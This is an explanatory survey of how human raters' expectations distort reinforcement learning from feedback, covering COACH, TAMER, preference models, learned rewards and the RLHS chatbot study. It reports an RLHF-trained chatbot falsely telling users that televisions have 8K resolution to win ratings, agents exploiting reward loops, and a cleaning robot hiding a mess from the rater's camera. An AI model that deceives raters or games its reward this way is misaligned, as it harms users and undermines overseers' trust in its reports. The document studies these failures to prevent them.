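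The synopsis ratings illustrate both cases. When Marco and colleagues attributed every synopsis to AI, creativity scores rose by about 0.3 points, but the human synopses still led by 0.05. When they revealed whether a human or AI wrote each synopsis, expectations could differ between synopses, and the AI synopses' overall lead fell from 0.26 points to 0.11. Haverals and Martin's judges compared passages side by side, so their results show that labels can bias judgments even in direct comparisons.

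Blinding, or hiding where each response came from, removes the differences that labels create. Combined with comparison, it leaves much less for expectations to distort:

| Rating set-up | Likely source of expectations | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A trainer scores one learner as it improves | The learner's earlier behaviour | The score itself, and even its sign |
| Users rate a named product | Its name, its marketing and past use | The score, and comparisons between products |
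| Raters score unlabelled responses one at a time | Responses they have just read | The score, but mostly as noise if the order is random |
| Raters compare labelled responses | The labels | The choice of winner |
| Raters compare unlabelled responses to one prompt | The responses themselves | The choice, if the text reveals or suggests its source |

Random order helps because the previous responses then have no systematic connection with the next one. Contrast can still raise or lower a single score, but the error averages out over many raters. Developers can leave authorship and earlier scores out of an AI judge's prompt.

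Morabito and colleagues point out that anonymous tests don't blind raters who can recognise a model from its writing, and suggest asking raters what they expect so that researchers can adjust for it. Expectations can also affect what a rater asks for. In their acronym task, people who had read a flattering description wrote shorter prompts and submitted work that stayed closer to the model's own wording. Hiding the model's identity during rating would not undo these differences.

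The hardest cue to remove is one inside the response, such as an opening statement that the problem is probably too hard. Even in an unlabelled side-by-side comparison, it lowers raters' expectations for that answer alone. Raters would then score the answer higher if contrast is the stronger effect, and lower if assimilation is. The experiments on people described here used cues in labels, descriptions or earlier behaviour, so they don't establish which effect would be stronger.

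## What does a policy learn from raters whose expectations are wrong?

What a policy learns from these raters depends on how the training algorithm uses their ratings. If it treats ratings as advantages, a rater can expect too much or too little without harming learning, as long as the error is the same for every action. But a policy can unlearn good behaviour, even when the rater makes no mistake, if the algorithm treats ratings as lasting scores.

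### Praise that fades

In COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm from MacGlashan and colleagues, a person takes the place of the critic. Its basic update is

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

where f is the person's rating. This is the policy-gradient update with f in place of G − b, so COACH treats the rating as an advantage. A good action's advantage fades towards zero as the policy comes to pick it almost every time.

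TAMER, an earlier method, assumes that a trainer's ratings come from a fixed internal reward function, which doesn't depend on how well the agent is currently doing (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*). A model learns to predict these ratings, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

This causes trouble when praise fades. Suppose TAMER predicts a score of 8 for staying still and 4 for driving forward. The trainer, now used to seeing the robot stay still, gives it only +1. If each rating moves the prediction halfway to that rating, two such ratings lower the 8 to 2.75, and the robot drives forward. Under COACH, each +1 would make the robot more likely to stay still.

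MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. It was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first gave it many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, then trained it to approach the cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but it drove forward after they gave it a single reward for this.

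COACH learned all five behaviours tested, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. The feedback came from a co-author who deliberately and gradually reduced their praise. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a trainer behaves as COACH assumes, not how often ordinary trainers do. Some of TAMER's failures also occurred because it could not reinforce a long series of past actions.

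### What the convergence proof asks of the rater

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH ignores the discount factor and can therefore settle on a policy that gives distant rewards too much weight. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. They proved that when ratings equal the current policy's advantages, E-COACH converges to a local optimum or possibly a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero.

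The proof requires the rater to know the value of each action and the current policy's average performance in each state, and to update that average as the policy learns. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a rater would have to look inside the learner to do this exactly, and can otherwise only estimate its policy by watching it.

COACH's basic update needs less. On average, the rating only has to equal the action's true value minus some number that doesn't depend on the action, which is the condition that makes an ordinary baseline harmless. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions worth 0.8 and 0.4, so its true average is 0.6:

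| What the rater expects | Rating of the better action | Rating of the worse action | Average gradient towards the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 from both | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 from both | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 from the better, 0.3 from the worse | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.05 |

A rater who expects 0.9 from both actions does no harm on average. In the last row, the rater's expectation depends on the action, and the policy learns to prefer the worse one. This could happen if the worse answer opens with a warning that it will probably fail, because the rater would then expect less of it.

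The cancellation also requires a fine enough rating scale. If the only ratings are thumbs up and thumbs down, a rater who expects 0.9 from both actions gives both a thumbs down, and the policy can't learn which one is better.

A rater's wrong expectations affect E-COACH more than the basic update, because E-COACH credits each action with all the feedback that follows it in the episode. When the ratings are exact advantages, the later ones average zero and add only noise. But suppose the rater expects too much of a robot whenever it is in the kitchen, so that every rating there is 0.3 too low. Earlier actions that lead to the kitchen are then penalized too, and the robot learns to avoid the kitchen. If the rater is equally harsh everywhere, the robot can still reduce the total penalty by ending the episode sooner.

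### What are people comparing?

When RLHF uses comparisons, a person chooses between two short clips of behaviour, and the trainer looks for a reward function that explains the choices. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing the first clip is σ(score₁ − score₂). Researchers have proposed three ways to define a clip's score:

| Model | Score of a clip |
|---|---|
| Reward so far | Sum of r(s, a) |
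| Summed advantage | Sum of A*(s, a) |
| Reward so far plus expected future reward | Sum of r(s, a), plus V(final state) |

Most RLHF work uses the first model, which doesn't include the rater's expectations. In the second, A* compares each action with the best possible one, whereas COACH compares it with the current policy's average. A* is therefore zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. In the third, V is the reward the rater expects after the clip ends.

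*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the second model, called the regret model because regret is the summed advantage with its sign reversed. The paper illustrates it with two clips of a fast car. In one the car is about to hit a brick wall, and in the other it scrapes the wall and escapes. The first model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car about to crash, because that car has not yet lost any reward.

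They tested the first two models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the reward-so-far model and 50% for guessing. With the difference in reward between two clips held fixed, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed. This is evidence that people's expectations influence their comparisons, although the regret model's lead is small.

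The regret model assumes that raters can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues deliberately designed a task in which bad moves were easy to spot but the best ones were not. But they also trained the participants and excluded those who misunderstood the task, so the study provides little evidence about raters with badly wrong beliefs.

### A rater who believes the grid wraps around

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a rater who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right.

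Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, with the robot in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 7. The robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure. In the first clip, the robot takes one step left and ends six steps from the treasure. In the second, it takes two steps right and ends three steps away. The mistaken rater thinks the first clip ends one step from the treasure.

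| Model | Correct beliefs: left clip | Correct beliefs: right clip | Mistaken beliefs: left clip | Mistaken beliefs: right clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Summed advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Reward so far plus expected future reward | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Under the reward-so-far model, a rater prefers the left clip whatever they believe, because that clip contains fewer steps. Under the other two models, a rater prefers the right clip if their beliefs are correct and the left clip if they are mistaken.

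The models also differ in what the trainer concludes from the mistaken choice. If the trainer uses the summed-advantage model and assumes the rater knows that the grid doesn't wrap around, the trainer can explain the choice only by inferring a large reward on the left. The policy then learns to go there.

With the third model, the trainer fits the reward function and the rater's expectations separately. The left edge gets a high expected future reward but no reward of its own, so the trainer can discard the expectation and keep the true goal. With enough comparisons, the trainer can tell the two apart, because a reward at the edge would count whenever a clip passes through it, while the expectation counts only when a clip ends there.

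Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses what the rater wants from endless futures. The second is that the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The rater must imagine every future with the same policy and the same rules of movement. The starting state must also not affect how often the imagined robot visits each state in the long run.

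If both axioms hold, any reward function that, combined with some set of expectations, explains the rater's choices also expresses the rater's true goal, even if the rules the rater imagines are false. The theorem covers tasks that never end, in which adding a constant to every reward makes no difference.

The third model can't correct every kind of mistake. This table shows whether unlimited data would recover the true goal, depending on how people really choose and which model the trainer assumes:

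| How people really choose | Trainer assumes reward so far | Trainer assumes summed advantage | Trainer assumes reward plus expected future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Summed advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summed advantage, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Reward so far plus expected future reward | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The third model is never worse than the other two here. But none of the three recovers the goal if people judge each move by how good they think it is and are wrong about its effects.

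The paper's experiment used two simulated raters with the same goal on a 5 × 5 grid, one of whom wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. Training recovered the same reward function from both, but it took roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot of data for 25 cells.

Learning was slower when the raters' expectations were larger relative to the rewards. Comparing only clips that ended in the same cell made learning faster, because the expectations then cancelled out. The simulated raters followed the third model exactly, so the experiment doesn't test whether real people follow it.

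### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people compare summed advantages but the trainer assumes they compare rewards, the learned "reward function" is actually an estimate of the optimal advantage function, A*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, found that this mistake is harmless if the estimate is exact. The best action in every state then scores 0 and all others score less, so only an optimal policy achieves the highest possible total, which is 0. Using A* as the reward is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the optimal value function as the potential.

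An inexact reward estimate can change the policy's goal. When both clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change which clip the formula favours, so the raters' choices can't determine the constant, even though it can determine whether the policy ever finishes the task.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step it takes until it reaches its goal. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, so going back and forth loses 2 points per cycle. If the learned advantages are all 1.5 too high, the same cycle gains 1 point, and the robot can earn unlimited reward by repeating it forever instead of reaching the goal.

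Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. They compared a policy trained with the learned scores as rewards to one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs. The researchers correctly predicted the better policy in 73 of those, based on whether any loop had a positive total score and whether it was better to finish the task or continue it.

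Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, partly solves the problem by giving the scores a fixed reference point. In the experiments, this moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. A simulated rater that followed the regret model provided all the preferences in these tests.

The constant doesn't matter when training scores one complete response at a time, as RLHF for chat models often does. There are no later scores to add up, so the response with the highest reward also has the highest advantage. Knox and colleagues suggest that this explains why RLHF works well even though its usual model of human choice fits people poorly.

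### Rewarding the steps instead of the goal

The consequences are worse if training learns the value of a state instead of the advantage of an action. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this in a task with three states. The agent earns 0 points while it waits in the first state, and each attempt to leave has a 1% chance of success. If it succeeds, it reaches the second state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to the third state, where it earns 100 points and returns to the first.

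The best policy keeps trying to move on and earns an average of 0.97 points per step. The second state is valuable only as a route to the third. Suppose the learned reward for the second state is +1 instead of −1, an error equal to 2% of the prize. Staying there forever then appears to earn 1 point per step, slightly more than the 0.99 that the best policy appears to earn. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the lowest possible.

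The standard way of learning rewards can cause a much larger error than this. Suppose raters choose by reward so far plus expected future reward, and every comparison shows two single steps from the same state. The reward in the shared starting state cancels, so the choice depends only on the value of the state each step leads to. Marklund and colleagues proved that a trainer who assumes people compare only rewards will then learn the value function, plus a constant, as the reward. With longer clips, the trainer learns a mixture of reward and value.

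In this example the rater's expectations are correct, and the trainer causes the failure by treating them as rewards. An advantage would not reward the agent for staying in the second state, because it subtracts the value of the state the agent was already in.

These results are mathematical and involve no raters, real or simulated. Marklund and colleagues point to Atari experiments from 2018 as a possible real case. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there indefinitely. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, where the game gave no points. The agent's behavior fits the theory, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

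### Rating the outcome instead of the forecast

Someone who has just received advice usually can't know yet whether it was good, so their rating includes a forecast, much as a bootstrapped return does. The rater bases this forecast on advice the policy wrote, so the policy can raise its rating by making the rater too optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the features and prices of three options, but the user had to ask about the features. The user then chose one option or none, and rated the service.

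The researchers scored what the user actually got. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing something that failed the user's requirement scored −1. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

For training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the user and compared pairs of conversations. In ordinary RLHF, it judged them before learning how the purchase turned out. In the researchers' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought really had 8K resolution. They trained Llama chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons per task.

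In the shopping task, ordinary RLHF steadily raised the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's satisfaction ratings while the true score fell below zero. Training with RLHS raised both. In one example, the chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with RLHS truthfully said that none did.

The researchers then had 200 real people use two finished 8-billion-parameter chatbots, with half assigned to each. The participants rated the service before and after they found out whether their purchase met the requirement:

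| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, although one served them much worse. Training on those ratings would have barely favored the honest chatbot. But real people only tested the finished chatbots, and a language model provided all the training feedback. The study therefore doesn't show how quickly or how far training on real people's first impressions would make a chatbot misleading.

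Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even when the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot's words don't affect the simulator's errors. Using simulated outcomes therefore removes the incentive to mislead the rater about the outcome. Some bias remains because the chatbot still influences what the user buys. If the simulator consistently overrates expensive televisions, for instance, training will favour advice that sells them.

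### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also be wrong about what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies this problem theoretically. As Marklund and Van Roy describe it, a person comparing two clips often can't see everything the agent did, so their feedback can reward behaviour that looks good when the real situation is bad.

Suppose a rater watches a cleaning robot through a camera. If the robot cleans, it succeeds 70% of the time and leaves a visible mess otherwise. If it pushes the mess out of view, the room always looks clean. The rater scores a visible mess 0 and a room that looks clean b, the rater's estimate of the probability that it really is clean. Cleaning then earns 0.7b on average, and hiding the mess earns b.

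The robot earns more by hiding the mess whenever b is above zero. A suspicious rater who lowers b does not change this, because both rewards fall in the same proportion. Correcting the rater's average expectation is not enough, because the rater still gives the same score to two rooms that look alike. A simulated outcome would help only if it included what the camera missed.
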